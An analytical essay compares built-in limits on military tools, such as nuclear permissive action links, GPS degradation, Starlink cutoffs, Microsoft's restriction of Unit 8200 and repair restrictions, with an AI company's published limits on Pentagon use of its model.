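Unlike a ban in a contract or a statute, a lock inside a weapon can work even when people are unwilling to obey. The United States began fitting such locks, called permissive action links, to its nuclear weapons in the 1960s. A weapon with one will not arm until somebody enters a code, which a higher headquarters can withhold until the president orders the weapon's use. These locks are the best evidence that a constraint built into a weapon can strengthen civilian control, although the lock on one important missile seems to have had no effect for years.

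### Why Kennedy wanted locks

During the 1950s the United States stationed nuclear weapons in Europe for its NATO allies to use in a war. Americans were supposed to keep custody of them until the president released them, but in practice their control could be weak. Late in 1960, members of a congressional committee toured the bases with Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. On one runway they found an allied aircraft loaded with working nuclear weapons, with an allied pilot in the cockpit and a single young American sentry on guard. Agnew asked the sentry what he would do if the pilot suddenly took off. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

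President John F. Kennedy wondered whether such arrangements were even legal, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. He and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending weapons to the allies until plans for locks were under way. On June 6, 1962, Kennedy ordered locks for every nuclear weapon in NATO commands, including those assigned to American forces. Attached to the order, the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), was a memorandum by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who listed four things a lock might do:

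- stop a single deranged person from using a weapon;
- meet the legal and political requirements of American control;
- prevent American or allied troops from using weapons without authority in a crisis or in battle;
- make a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that seized it.

Wiesner thought each aim was technically harder than the one before. The equipment then available would probably achieve the first and would deter unauthorized use by troops. The last required a weapon that would destroy itself if somebody tampered with the lock, and nobody had built one yet.

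He also priced five versions of the program. The smallest, at $2.9 million, covered only the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on allied aircraft kept on alert. Kennedy chose the largest, which would cost $23.4 million and take until August 1964. In March 1963 the US National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) moved the program ahead of others. During the Cuban missile crisis a few months earlier, the Jupiters in Turkey still had no locks, so the American commander there had orders to destroy them rather than let anyone launch them without Kennedy's permission.

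### How a lock works

The details of the locks on nuclear weapons are secret, but a declassified proposal from 1961 explains the principle. Engineers would bury a decoder deep inside the weapon, where it would interrupt the circuits that arm the bomb, and run a cable from it to a socket near the surface. The decoder would complete the circuits only if someone entered the correct code at the socket. To get around the lock, a thief would have to take the bomb apart and put it back together. Some of the first locks were simpler mechanical combination locks, which covered the socket for a plug that the bomb needed to arm.

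The code that makes the weapon usable is separate from the order to use it. The order carries its own proof that it is genuine, but a crew without the code cannot comply.

Early electromechanical locks on nuclear weapons took about four digits, which allows 10,000 combinations. At ten seconds a try, a thief could test them all in about 28 hours. Later locks take six or twelve digits and disable the weapon after too many wrong entries. If a twelve-digit lock allowed ten tries, someone guessing at random would have one chance in 100 billion of opening it.

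### The always/never dilemma

The armed forces resisted the locks for years. A lock that prevents unauthorized use of a weapon may also prevent use that the president has authorized, for example if an attack has destroyed the headquarters that holds the code. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness.

A nuclear weapon must always work when political leaders order its use, even after a surprise attack, and must never go off by accident or without proper authority. Scholars call this the always/never dilemma. Measures that help with one requirement tend to hurt the other. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, add a third requirement, that civilians control nuclear weapons much more tightly than ordinary ones. Some ways of tightening that control make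 the always/never dilemma worse.

Peter Feaver's study of American nuclear command, *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), distinguished two kinds of control. Under assertive control, political leaders keep the weapons under central authority and give priority to preventing unauthorized use. Under delegative control, they give lower-ranking commanders the authority and ability to use the weapons, which favors being able to fire them when needed. The difference matters most when an attack cuts off contact with the leaders. Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, explains that an assertive system then fails safe, because nobody can fire, while a delegative system fails deadly, because the crews still can.

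Locks are a tool of assertive control, but American presidents were also delegating authority to use nuclear weapons at the same time. In the 1950s, Dwight Eisenhower approved instructions that let commanders use them if there was no time to reach him. Feaver and Geers report that up to seven senior commanders held some authority of this kind between his presidency and Gerald Ford's. To use that authority on a locked weapon, a commander would have needed the codes in advance. But a commander who has the codes can make an unauthorized launch look authorized to everyone below him, so the lock restrains only his subordinates.

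Narang objects to sorting countries into two types, because every nuclear state has to let its crews fire eventually and must choose when. *Beyond the Rubicon* (Arceneaux, 2019) therefore adds a third type, conditional control, in which leaders keep the weapons centralized in peacetime but, early in a crisis, hand over the ability to use them. Conditional control better describes what a lock offers. Wiesner had pointed out that any level of command could hold the unlocking code, and that officials could, if necessary, give it to the American custodian in the field and restore the previous readiness.

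That flexibility helped persuade the armed forces to accept the locks. In a crisis they could spread weapons out, which made them harder for an enemy to destroy, while leaders kept control over their use. Even so, installation was slow. When fighting over Cyprus brought Greece and Turkey close to war in 1974, the defense secretary learned that many of the smaller nuclear weapons in the region had no locks, and it took two more years to finish installing them.

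### The disputed code of eight zeros

Kennedy's 1962 order did not cover the Minuteman, a long-range missile kept in underground silos in the United States. The US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision on that missile until engineers had studied whether a lock was feasible. The Air Force later installed launch panels with eight-digit codes. In 2004 Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote that Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, had set every code to 00000000 and made sure the crews knew it. He thought the command worried more about obstacles to a wartime launch than about an unauthorized one. Blair recalled that Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, was outraged when he learned of this decades later.

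After lawmakers asked about the story, the military told Congress that it had never used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). Blair (2015) replied with documents. Under a 1973 manual, crews had to keep the code switches at 00000000 "under normal conditions". The launch checklist had no step for entering a different code, only one for turning a nearby switch. After new panels arrived in 1977, crews had to enter a code that came with the launch order. Strategic Air Command wanted to save staff by letting one of the two crew members sleep on duty, so it needed a technical substitute for the rule that two people must watch each other.

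The manual alone doesn't prove Blair's claim, because a launch is hardly a normal condition. For the launch, he relies on the gap in the checklist and the memories of former crews. But he also quotes Strategic Air Command's own history, which says the 1977 change removed the code from the launch centers and ended their "independent launch capability". Until then, the crews already had the code, whatever its digits were, so the lock did not make them wait for permission. The crews' discipline and the rules they followed prevented an unauthorized launch. F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button* explains that the codes now come from outside.

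Under the test drawn from Huntington, no outsider may come between an order and the officer who carries it out. A working lock on a nuclear weapon easily passes, because the code comes down the same chain of command as the order. The lock does limit officers' freedom to decide whether to start a nuclear war, but Huntington left such decisions to statesmen.

By Janowitz's standard, the result is mixed. Legislators found the problem and an elected president dealt with it, but he did so in an order kept secret from voters. The lock also has no public values built in, since it opens for any order that comes with the right code. CSIS's *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control* notes that only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. The lock therefore guards against disobedient officers but not against a reckless president.

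Kennedy's program does well on Feaver's test of whether officials can see a limit, weigh it and remove it. Kennedy compared five versions and their costs, and officials could lift the limit by releasing a numeric code. The Minuteman lock does badly. If Blair is right, officers shirked by making the safeguard useless, and civilians didn't notice for years because they never checked how the lock was set.

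### British submarines without locks

Britain has strict civilian control of its nuclear weapons without any such locks. Only the prime minister, or a deputy the prime minister has named, can order a launch. John Gower, a retired rear admiral who oversaw nuclear policy at the defense ministry, writes in *United Kingdom* (2019) that British officers have no formal role even in advising on whether to launch. He explains that locks would defeat Britain's policy of "last resort". Each new prime minister writes a letter to the captain of every missile submarine, to be opened only if an attack seems to have destroyed the British government. Nobody would then be left to send a code, so the submarine sails with everything it needs to fire.

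Britain relies on people rather than technical locks. Two specially authorized operators handle a launch message at every stage. On the submarine, two officers other than the captain check that the message is genuine. In 2007, the BBC reported that a crew could in theory launch without a code from London. The ministry replied that locks were "not relevant" because a launch requires key members of the 150-person crew to take part, according to Space Daily's *Britain defends nuclear safeguards after BBC report* (2007). This argument is weaker than Gower's because a captain might deceive the crew into helping.

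No outsider comes between the prime minister and the captain, so the British system passes Huntington's test. It depends heavily on the professionalism that Huntington valued and the loyalty to society that Janowitz valued. It does less well on Feaver's test, because officials can hardly monitor a submarine whose safety depends on staying hidden. The government was also slow to explain the system. In Hansard (1995), the record of Parliament, a minister declined to say whether the missiles had coded locks, and the last-resort procedures became public only in 2008.

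So civilian control does not require locks where a weapon is hard to steal and many trained people share the work of firing it. The aircraft that Agnew saw met neither condition.

### GPS and the deliberate error

From 1990 the Pentagon deliberately made the Global Positioning System (GPS) less accurate for civilians, to keep enemies from using it to guide weapons. GPS satellites broadcast the time, and a receiver calculates its position from how long each signal takes to arrive. Radio waves travel so fast that an error of 300 billionths of a second in a satellite's clock shifts the measured distance by 90 meters. Under a policy called selective availability, the Pentagon introduced small errors that only receivers with military keys could correct. Civilian receivers were accurate to about 100 meters.

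Selective availability, the policy of deliberately adding errors to civilian GPS signals, hampered American troops during the Gulf War of 1991. The armed forces had too few military receivers, so they bought thousands of civilian ones, and the Pentagon switched the errors off until after the war. Later in the decade the Coast Guard broadcast corrections that removed most of the error near American coasts, so one part of the government was in effect paying to undo the work of another. President Bill Clinton ended selective availability on May 1, 2000, and civilian receivers became roughly ten times more accurate overnight. In 2007 the government decided to buy future satellites without the feature.

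Few limits could do better on Feaver's test than the GPS errors. Officials knew what harm the errors did and whom they affected, and could remove them within hours. The policy also does well by Janowitz's standard because it was public, so shipping companies and other users could campaign against it. American commanders did not have to deal with an outsider. But the case is weaker evidence about civilian control than the nuclear locks are, because the Pentagon aimed the limit at civilians and foreigners and restricted its own soldiers only by accident.

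Foreign armed forces that used the civilian GPS signal did depend on an outside government, the United States. The European Union built its own satellite system, Galileo, partly to end that dependence.

### The F-35 and the "kill switch"

The F-35 fighter, made by the American company Lockheed Martin, creates a deeper dependence. Twenty countries have joined the program, according to Lockheed Martin's *There Is No Kill Switch Pentagon Denies F35 Rumours*. In March 2025 the United States abruptly cut off military aid and intelligence to Ukraine, and the European press repeated an old rumor that Washington could disable allies' F-35s remotely with a hidden "kill switch". Fortune's *Trump's trade war could claim a new victim* (2025) described a fear that Washington would use such a feature to coerce buyers in a future war.

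Officials responded within days. TWZ's *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* (2025) quotes Belgium's chief of defense, General Frederik Vansina, who said there was no indication that the jets could be disabled remotely and that the F-35 "is not a remote-controlled aircraft". The Swiss defense department said that nobody could block the jets by interfering with their electronics, and that Switzerland could use its weapons in its own defense without anyone's consent. On March 18 the Pentagon office that runs the F-35 program said, "There is no kill switch." Breaking Defense (2025) reported that two allies had by then said publicly that they were reconsidering their future fighters.

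No evidence of a kill switch has emerged, and the denials are probably true, but buyers still depend on the United States. Vansina himself added that the program relies on worldwide logistics, with spare parts circulating among the countries that fly the jet. An F-35 identifies enemy radars by comparing their signals with a library of known threats, which most buyers get from an American air base in Florida. If Washington withheld parts, maintenance software and new threat data, the jets could still take off the next morning, but over the following months fewer would be fit to fly and their threat data would go out of date.

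The United States has also used its control over deliveries. In 2019 it expelled Turkey from the F-35 program for buying a Russian air defense system. It also kept the F-35s that Turkey had already bought, which it could do without a remote switch because the jets were still on American soil.

From a buyer's point of view, the F-35 does poorly on the three tests. If the Swiss are right, Washington doesn't approve each mission, but in a long war it could decide whether a buyer's air force could still carry out its government's orders. The officials who would make that decision answer to American voters, not Belgian or Swiss ones. Buyers know broadly that they are dependent, but they cannot inspect all the software, and switching to another fighter takes many years. Israel is in a stronger position because it negotiated the right to install its own electronics and do its own maintenance. Margaret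 Kosal, a former Pentagon official quoted in OPB's *The F-35 could be a casualty of Trump's soured relations with Europe* (2025), saw the alarm as a sign of lost confidence in the United States. That seems right, since the aircraft was no more dependent on Washington in March 2025 than a year earlier.

The Pentagon was in a similar position with Claude Gov, since Anthropic could withhold the next model. Hegseth called a supplier's influence over American forces intolerable, though his department had much the same influence over its allies' air forces. The Pentagon can reply that it is part of an allied government with treaty obligations, whereas Anthropic is a company, but those obligations had not reassured everyone in Europe.

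### Who holds the key

Elected officials ordered the locks on nuclear weapons, government laboratories designed them, and the government holds the codes. By contrast, a company decides what it trains its AI model to refuse, and no official has a code that overrides those refusals.

A lock opens for anyone with the right code, whatever the target, whereas a trained refusal depends mainly on what the user asks for. A model trained to refuse might therefore obstruct an abusive president, which no nuclear lock can do, but it might also obstruct a lawful order.

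The nuclear locks nevertheless weaken one argument against vendor limits. Judge Katsas feared that an AI model might stop working in the middle of an important operation. For more than half a century, American forces have planned to fight with weapons that will not work unless the person giving the order has the right authority, even though an error in that system could lose a nuclear war. They accepted that risk because they knew about the locks, trained with them and could get the codes from their own superiors. A machine that doesn't carry out an order is therefore compatible with command authority if the right official can make it work.

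An AI supplier could build a limit on the same principle. A model might decline to compile files on Americans until a named official entered an authorization, and the system would record who had done so and why. The company would build the limit, but the government would control the authorization. This wouldn't stop a president determined to misuse the model, but an official would have to take responsibility for each use, and Congress could ask to see the records. As with the Minuteman panels, the authorization code might be left where any operator could use it, so inspectors would have to check that it was kept secret.

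## Technical limits that companies imposed: Starlink, Microsoft, Apple and repair restrictions

Some commercial products do have the kind of remote switch that F-35 buyers feared in 2025. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, can turn off its Starlink internet service over a chosen area from its offices in California, and Microsoft can close a customer's cloud account. Some companies have used such switches against armed forces and spy agencies, and others have refused to help them. The consequences have ranged from a failed military encirclement to almost nothing, depending largely on whether officials knew about the limit beforehand and could get the same service elsewhere.

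### Starlink in Ukraine, 2022 and 2023

Ukraine's army began relying on Starlink soon after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. In late September, while the army was trying to retake the Kherson region, Musk told a senior SpaceX engineer to cut coverage there and in some other occupied areas. Three people familiar with the order described it to Reuters, whose investigation the Daily Asian Age published as *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025). SpaceX employees deactivated at least a hundred terminals.

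Nobody seems to have warned the Ukrainians about the Starlink blackout. Drones watching Russian troops lost their connection, and artillery units that used Starlink to aim struggled to hit their targets. A Ukrainian military official said an attempt to surround Russian troops at the town of Beryslav failed as a result. Ukrainian officials made panicked calls to the Pentagon, which could tell them little. The blackout delayed the advance, but Ukraine later recaptured Beryslav and the city of Kherson.

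SpaceX called the Reuters report inaccurate without identifying an error. Reuters relied on anonymous sources, but people who knew about the order and people who lost their connections gave consistent accounts. The three who knew about the order believed that Musk feared Russia would respond to Ukraine's advance with nuclear weapons. Some senior American officials shared that fear.

The fear may have been reasonable, but how much nuclear risk to accept is the kind of decision Huntington reserved for statesmen, and Musk held no office in either country. His order put an outsider between Ukrainian commanders and their troops during a battle, which is the clearest failure of Huntington's test in any of these cases. It also failed the other two tests, because the public could not judge a secret order and Ukrainian officials could neither foresee the limit nor remove it.

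The better-known story about Crimea is less certain. Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, wrote in 2023 that Musk had ordered Starlink coverage there turned off in September 2022 to prevent a Ukrainian attack on Russian ships at Sevastopol. Musk replied that Starlink had never covered Crimea and that he had only refused Ukraine's request to turn it on for the attack. Isaacson later conceded that his account was flawed.

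If Musk's version is right, he did not withdraw any coverage. Commanders can also plan around a fixed coverage boundary. But once Ukraine had asked for an exception, Musk was deciding whether a particular attack could go ahead as planned. Michael complained of much the same arrangement when he said Anthropic expected the Pentagon to call it for exceptions, although Musk, unlike Anthropic, could enforce his answer.

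In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had taken steps to keep Ukraine from using Starlink for some purposes, such as attacking with drones, because it had never meant the service for offensive use. She did not describe the steps, so Ukrainian planners did not learn exactly which uses were limited. They had already built much of their communications around the service.

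### Who controls Starshield?

The Pentagon responded by hiring SpaceX to provide satellite service for Ukraine, which it confirmed in June 2023. The New York Times reported that the deal let the Pentagon decide where several hundred new terminals would work. Ukraine's forces came to use Starshield, the military version of Starlink.

At first, new limits in 2026 helped Ukraine. Russian drone units had been using Starlink terminals to strike deep inside the country, including at moving vehicles on the highway between Pokrovsk and Dnipro, a main supply route. SpaceX cut off Russian users at the request of Ukraine's defense ministry, according to 24 Канал's *Федоров рассказал подробности разговора с Маском, после которого россиянам отключили Starlink* (2026). The company also made terminals lose their connection above a certain speed, so they were useless on fast drones but still worked in trenches.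 Ukrainian terminals were not affected because they had access to Starshield's protocols, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026). The cutoff strengthened command authority because the ministry responsible for Ukraine's defense had requested it.

On October 14, 2026, Ukraine's own Starshield terminals began losing their connections at speeds above 160 kilometers per hour, and several operations failed. The next day the threshold fell to between 60 and 80 kilometers per hour. A drone takes an hour and 40 minutes to cover 100 kilometers at 60 kilometers per hour, compared with about 38 minutes at 160. Meduza's *Ukrainian military says SpaceX restricted Starlink terminals without warning* (2026) reported that Ukrainian officials said they had no warning of the limits. Some Ukrainian media said full service was back on the morning of October 15, but according to Meduza's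 longer account, the speed limit rose again only on October 16.

This time the company may not have made the decision. Two American officials and a Western official told Reuters that the order came from inside the White House in a message to Pentagon leaders. The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026) says the order came amid tensions over Ukraine's strikes on Russian refineries. Musk said the US government owns and controls Starshield. But a senior official said the order had not come from the president, and other sources denied that the administration was involved at all, according to Meduza's *Order to restrict Starlink’s operations in Ukraine came from White House* (2026).

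If Trump or Hegseth gave the order, American civilian control was working, however much the decision harmed Ukraine. An aide who gave it without their authority would have bypassed the chain of command. Members of Congress have had trouble finding out which happened. Nine senators of both parties asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate, warning that the disruption may have endangered Americans in Ukraine, according to Anadolu's *US senators seek Pentagon watchdog probe into reported Starshield disruptions in Ukraine* (2026). Two senior House Democrats, DeLauro and McCollum (2026), gave Hegseth 30 days to report who had authorized the restrictions and under what authority.

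On November 12, Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelenskyy reported further restrictions on access to Starshield (Jewett, 2026, *Ukraine Reports More Restrictions to Starshield Access*). The same day, *US Congress presses Trump and Musk over Ukraine's loss of Starshield access* (RBC-Ukraine, 2026) reported that more than 100 members of Congress were demanding an explanation and the immediate return of service. Ukraine's top diplomat in Washington told Raufoglu that neither the Pentagon nor SpaceX had explained the limits to Kyiv (*Ukraine Still Awaiting US Answers On Starlink Restrictions As Lawmakers Demand Probe*).

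Buying control over Starlink access therefore solved the problem of 2022 only for the United States. Ukraine now depended on the U.S. government instead of Musk, and it had no comparable network to switch to. The Pentagon contract also made the limits less transparent in one respect, since SpaceX and the government can each say the other is responsible for them.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft's dispute with the Israeli military concerned surveillance rather than combat, and the company had announced its limit in advance. Its standard terms prohibit customers from using its services for mass surveillance of civilians. In a May 2025 statement, the company said its terms applied to Israel's defense ministry as they did to any other customer (Microsoft, 2025).

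On August 6, 2025, The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, Israel's equivalent of the US National Security Agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The project dated from a 2021 meeting between Microsoft's chief executive and the unit's commander. People in the unit described its scale as "a million calls an hour". The archive, in a Dutch data center, held up to 8,000 terabytes, according to a Guardian report that the Irish Examiner reprinted as *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*.

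Microsoft could not look at the recordings because it had promised not to open customers' files. Instead, it hired a law firm, which examined Microsoft's own records of storage, spending and correspondence. The records supported parts of the report. On September 25, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled some of the ministry's cloud storage and AI services. Microsoft had informed Israeli officials late the previous week. It also gave the ministry a chance to show that its use had complied with the terms, according to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*.

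Microsoft's restriction seems to have inconvenienced Unit 8200 without ending its surveillance. The unit had moved the recordings out of the Netherlands in early August, within days of the Guardian report, and reportedly planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Military officials told Israeli newspapers that the restriction had not harmed operations. Analysts quoted in Israel Hayom's *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services* (2025) thought intelligence analysis, which the military uses to prepare strikes in Gaza, might become less efficient for a while.

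The officials' assurance was too broad. A filing in an American court in October 2026 showed that Israel's domestic security service had been unable to reach the original recordings of a suspect's calls since September 2025, because Microsoft had blocked the cloud services that held them. American prosecutors want to use copies of six of those calls against the man, whom they accuse of taking part in the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. The Yeshiva World's *Microsoft Cloud Restrictions Complicate U.S. Case Against October 7 Suspect* (2026) reports that the copies may still be usable and that no ruling on them was known. A limit meant to protect civilians from mass surveillance also hindered an ordinary criminal case.

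Microsoft's limit mostly passes Huntington's test because the company enforced a published rule and did not review individual operations. It came much closer to an approval role in the weeks after October 7, when its employees weighed individual Israeli requests for emergency help with rescuing hostages, granting some and refusing others. This help went beyond the company's normal contract, and any supplier may decline to do favors.

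Microsoft's public rule counts in its favor by Janowitz's standard, though the company applied it only after a newspaper investigation and amid pressure from employees and investors. Israeli voters could not hold Microsoft to account, but the Palestinians whose calls Israel recorded in Gaza and the West Bank could not vote in Israeli elections. An outside check is therefore more justified than it would be if the people under surveillance could vote. Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft should avoid contributing to rights abuses* (2025) quotes an official of the organization calling the cut-off "an important first step".

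Berger (2025), in *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*, argues that companies may be the only effective check on a spy agency, because courts tend to defer to the executive on national security and an agency facing public anger over an intelligence failure is unlikely to restrain itself. But he doubts that companies are well placed to judge, and asks whether one that objects to a surveillance program must also worry about the program's use of Word and Excel. *Microsoft's Kill Switch Over Israel's National Security*, an opinion article from the Israel Democracy Institute, treats Microsoft's decision as a warning that Israel's other digital systems are vulnerable too. The institute has also described cloud companies as "de facto regulators of states".

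Israel does well on Feaver's test because its officials knew the terms and could change suppliers. By May 2026 defense units had moved much of their cloud work to Amazon and Google, and the ministry expected to renew a smaller contract with Microsoft at the end of the year, according to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*. Microsoft's country manager left after the company investigated whether the Israeli office had been open about the ministry's use of its systems. Microsoft is strengthening the checks it makes before signing national security contracts, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026). Checks at that stage disrupt a customer less than losing a service after years of use.

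Project Nimbus, the 2021 cloud contract between Israel, Amazon and Google, forbids the companies to suspend service as Microsoft did, even if Israel breaks their terms. According to a Guardian investigation excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Israeli officials feared the companies might give in to pressure from employees or shareholders. A company that restricted service would face a lawsuit and heavy financial penalties, according to The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink*. The ban goes further than an "any lawful use" clause because it removes the supplier's ordinary remedy for a broken contract. Microsoft's refusal thus helped move military work to suppliers that had given up the right to suspend service.

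### Qwest and Apple

Thompson wished that telephone companies had stood up to the National Security Agency (NSA), and Qwest, which served 14 western states, did. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the agency asked phone companies for records of who had called whom. Qwest's chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, asked whether the government had a warrant or other legal authority. According to a statement his lawyer issued in 2006, Nacchio learned that it had none and did not want to seek any. He concluded that handing over the records would break telecommunications law, and Qwest kept refusing until he left in June 2002.

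Qwest never gave the agency any records, so it had no access to cut off later. Its refusal left a regional gap in the agency's records, but the program continued with other companies' help. The public didn't learn of the refusal until USA Today reported it in May 2006. Nacchio later claimed that the government had punished Qwest by withholding classified contracts, but he never proved it. He made the claim while defending himself against insider trading charges, on which a jury convicted him in 2007.

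Qwest's refusal easily passes Huntington's test, because declining to hand over customers' records does not interfere with a military order. It also had a firmer basis than Anthropic's surveillance limit, because Nacchio was asking for legal process and the government could have removed his objection by getting a court order. In 2006 the agency began collecting call records in bulk under orders from the surveillance court. Congress voted in 2008 to give companies that had cooperated immunity from lawsuits. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that the bulk collection exceeded what the law allowed, and Congress ended it. That ruling concerned the later program, so it doesn't settle whether Nacchio was right about the earlier one, but it supports his suspicion that the agency was claiming too much authority.

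The weakness was that the refusal was kept secret from voters and most legislators, so it could not start a public debate, which is part of what Janowitz's test requires.

Apple publicly refused a court order to help the FBI unlock an iPhone on the day the order was issued. In December 2015, a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered the husband's work iPhone but could not unlock it, because the phone could erase its data after ten wrong passcodes and imposed growing delays between guesses. On February 16, 2016, a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would remove both obstacles. A computer trying a code every 80 milliseconds could then test all 10,000 four-digit codes in about 13 minutes.

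Apple had already given investigators the phone's older online backups. In an open letter, its chief executive, Tim Cook, refused to go further, arguing that the software could unlock other iPhones too. Apple then challenged the order in court. The government relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, a general law that lets courts issue orders they need to do their work. In a separate drug case, a magistrate judge in New York ruled on February 29 that this law did not allow a court to force Apple to help.

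The California court never ruled on Apple's challenge. The day before a hearing in March, the Justice Department said that an outside party had shown it another way to get into the phone, and a week later it had the data. Senator Dianne Feinstein said the FBI had paid about $900,000. The Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2018 that an outside vendor had developed most of a solution before the government went to court, but that the FBI unit responsible for the case had not known to ask. Investigators reportedly found nothing important on the phone.

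Of these companies, Apple best satisfied people who want public authorities to decide. It stated its position openly, asked a court to rule and invited Congress to settle the question. Congress considered a draft bill to compel such help but did not pass one. Berger calls the case a classic example of a technology company restraining surveillance through the courts. The case is less useful for understanding vendor limits on armed forces, because the FBI was conducting a criminal investigation and no military commander was waiting to act.

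### Google and Project Maven

Google left Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone footage program, by letting its contract expire rather than cutting off service. In June 2018, after employees protested against the program, Google told them it would not renew the contract, which ran until March 2019. That gave the Pentagon about nine months to find other suppliers, and Palantir became the most important of them.

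Google's exit fits Huntington's and Feaver's tests because the company took no part in decisions about particular missions and officials had time to replace it, though analysts lost some tools. Google also published AI principles that ruled out building AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated accepted norms. In 2024 a spokesperson told The Intercept (2024) that Google still would not design or deploy AI "as weapons or weapons systems, or for mass surveillance".

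In February 2025 Google removed both promises, less than seven years after making them. Voters and legislators had no say in either decision. The revised principles refer more generally to human oversight, international law and human rights. EFF, a digital rights group, insists that they still require Google to act against abuses of its cloud services. By April 2026 the company had agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful government purpose in classified work. Anyone who wants companies to protect citizens from military AI should find this reversal more worrying than the original exit, because later managers can drop a principle as easily as it was adopted.

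The terms a government signs may also differ from a company's public principles. Google said Israel's ministries had agreed to follow its standard policies under Project Nimbus. According to Israeli contract documents that The Intercept reviewed in 2024, "adjusted" terms replaced those policies.

### Repair restrictions

Suppliers of ordinary military equipment have long controlled how the armed forces repair it, although Hegseth said that a supplier must not control how the armed forces use what they buy. A manufacturer may deliver a vehicle or an engine but withhold the technical data, meaning the drawings, detailed manuals and diagnostic software that mechanics need. The motive is commercial, since operating and maintaining a weapon typically accounts for about 70 percent of its lifetime cost, and the company that controls repairs can earn money for decades.

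Repair restrictions work partly through contracts and partly through missing technical data. Federal rules give the Pentagon broad rights to data that it paid to develop and narrower rights to data a company developed with its own money. Even where the Pentagon has the rights, it has to order delivery of the data, and program offices have often failed to do so. A mechanic without the manual or the password for the diagnostic software has to wait for the company's technician. A warranty may also discourage repairs that troops could do themselves.

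Repair restrictions have less dramatic effects than a blackout, but they disrupt the military much more often. In 2019 Elle Ekman, a Marine Corps logistics officer, described Marines in Japan shipping engines back to contractors in the United States. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll has complained about a small control knob on the Black Hawk helicopter, which the Army could make for about $15 but the manufacturer sells only as part of a $47,000 assembly. Congress's Government Accountability Office found in 2023 that only about 55 percent of F-35s were fit to fly a mission at a given time, and it listed a lack of technical data as one of several causes.

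By Huntington's test, repair restrictions do worse than either of Anthropic's limits. A commander who wants a helicopter back in the air may have to wait for a contractor's permission or presence each time it breaks down. Manufacturers claim no public value beyond the general benefit of rewarding investment, so Janowitz's test gives them little support. By Feaver's test, officials failed as well as companies. Officials could read the terms before buying, but many did not secure the repair data while several companies were still competing for the contract. Once only one supplier was left, it could set the price.

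In April 2025 Hegseth told the Army to seek repair rights in its existing and future contracts. Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Tim Sheehy, a Republican, proposed making such rights a condition of military contracts. Both chambers put repair provisions in their defense bills for 2026, but negotiators dropped them from the final text in December 2025, after defense industry groups lobbied against them. The groups argued that companies would lose control of technology they had paid to develop and that commercial firms would stop selling to the Pentagon. Bowne's interviews with AI executives give some support to the claim that firms would stop selling.

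Under the Senate's stalled draft for 2027, contractors would only have to justify such restrictions. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has bargained and lobbied for repair rights. It has not treated manufacturers that insist on their terms as security risks, although it treated Anthropic as one.

### Notice and replacement

| Case | Notice before the limit took effect | Substitute | What the state did next |
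| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starlink at Kherson, 2022 | None known | None of similar quality | The Pentagon bought the service and some control over it |
| Starshield, October 2026 | None, according to Ukraine | None of similar quality | Members of Congress demanded an explanation |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Published terms, then several days' warning | Amazon and Google | Israel moved its data and much of its cloud work |
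| Qwest, 2001 | Refused at the outset | Other phone companies, outside Qwest's region | The NSA carried on with other companies |
| Apple, 2016 | Security features publicly known | A private hacking firm | The FBI paid the firm and dropped its case |
| Google, 2018 | About nine months | Other contractors | The Pentagon replaced Google |
| Repair restrictions | In the contract | Usually none after purchase | Hegseth and some legislators sought repair rights |

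Advance notice of a limit matters most during an operation. In August 2022, Ukrainian commanders learned that Starlink stopped at a certain line only when their screens went dark. If they had known earlier, they could have brought radios or planned a different attack. Microsoft's customer had some warning because the rule was old, but it had relied for about three years on the company not enforcing it. A published term gives poor warning if the supplier ignores it for years, so suppliers that intend to enforce their limits should check for violations early.

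Officials have known about repair restrictions for years and still cannot get around them, because only the manufacturers have the drawings. Advance notice of a limit is therefore not enough when a state has no substitute. When it does have one, even a sudden refusal mainly causes delay and expense.

The same substitutes make refusals weak protection for the people they are supposed to help. The NSA kept collecting records after Qwest refused, Israel could move its recordings to another cloud, and Maven grew after Google left. SpaceX made the most abrupt change to what an army could do, at Kherson, where it had no right to make the decision. A refusal by a replaceable company can still draw attention to a practice, as Apple's did, or make it slower and more expensive, but it cannot reliably stop a government that wants to continue.

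Anthropic published its limits in advance and could not switch Claude off remotely, so it could never interrupt a battle as SpaceX could. But the Pentagon's dependence on Claude in February 2026 was more like Ukraine's dependence on Starlink than Israel's on Microsoft. By September the Pentagon had largely replaced Claude, and Anthropic's refusal had become more like Google's.
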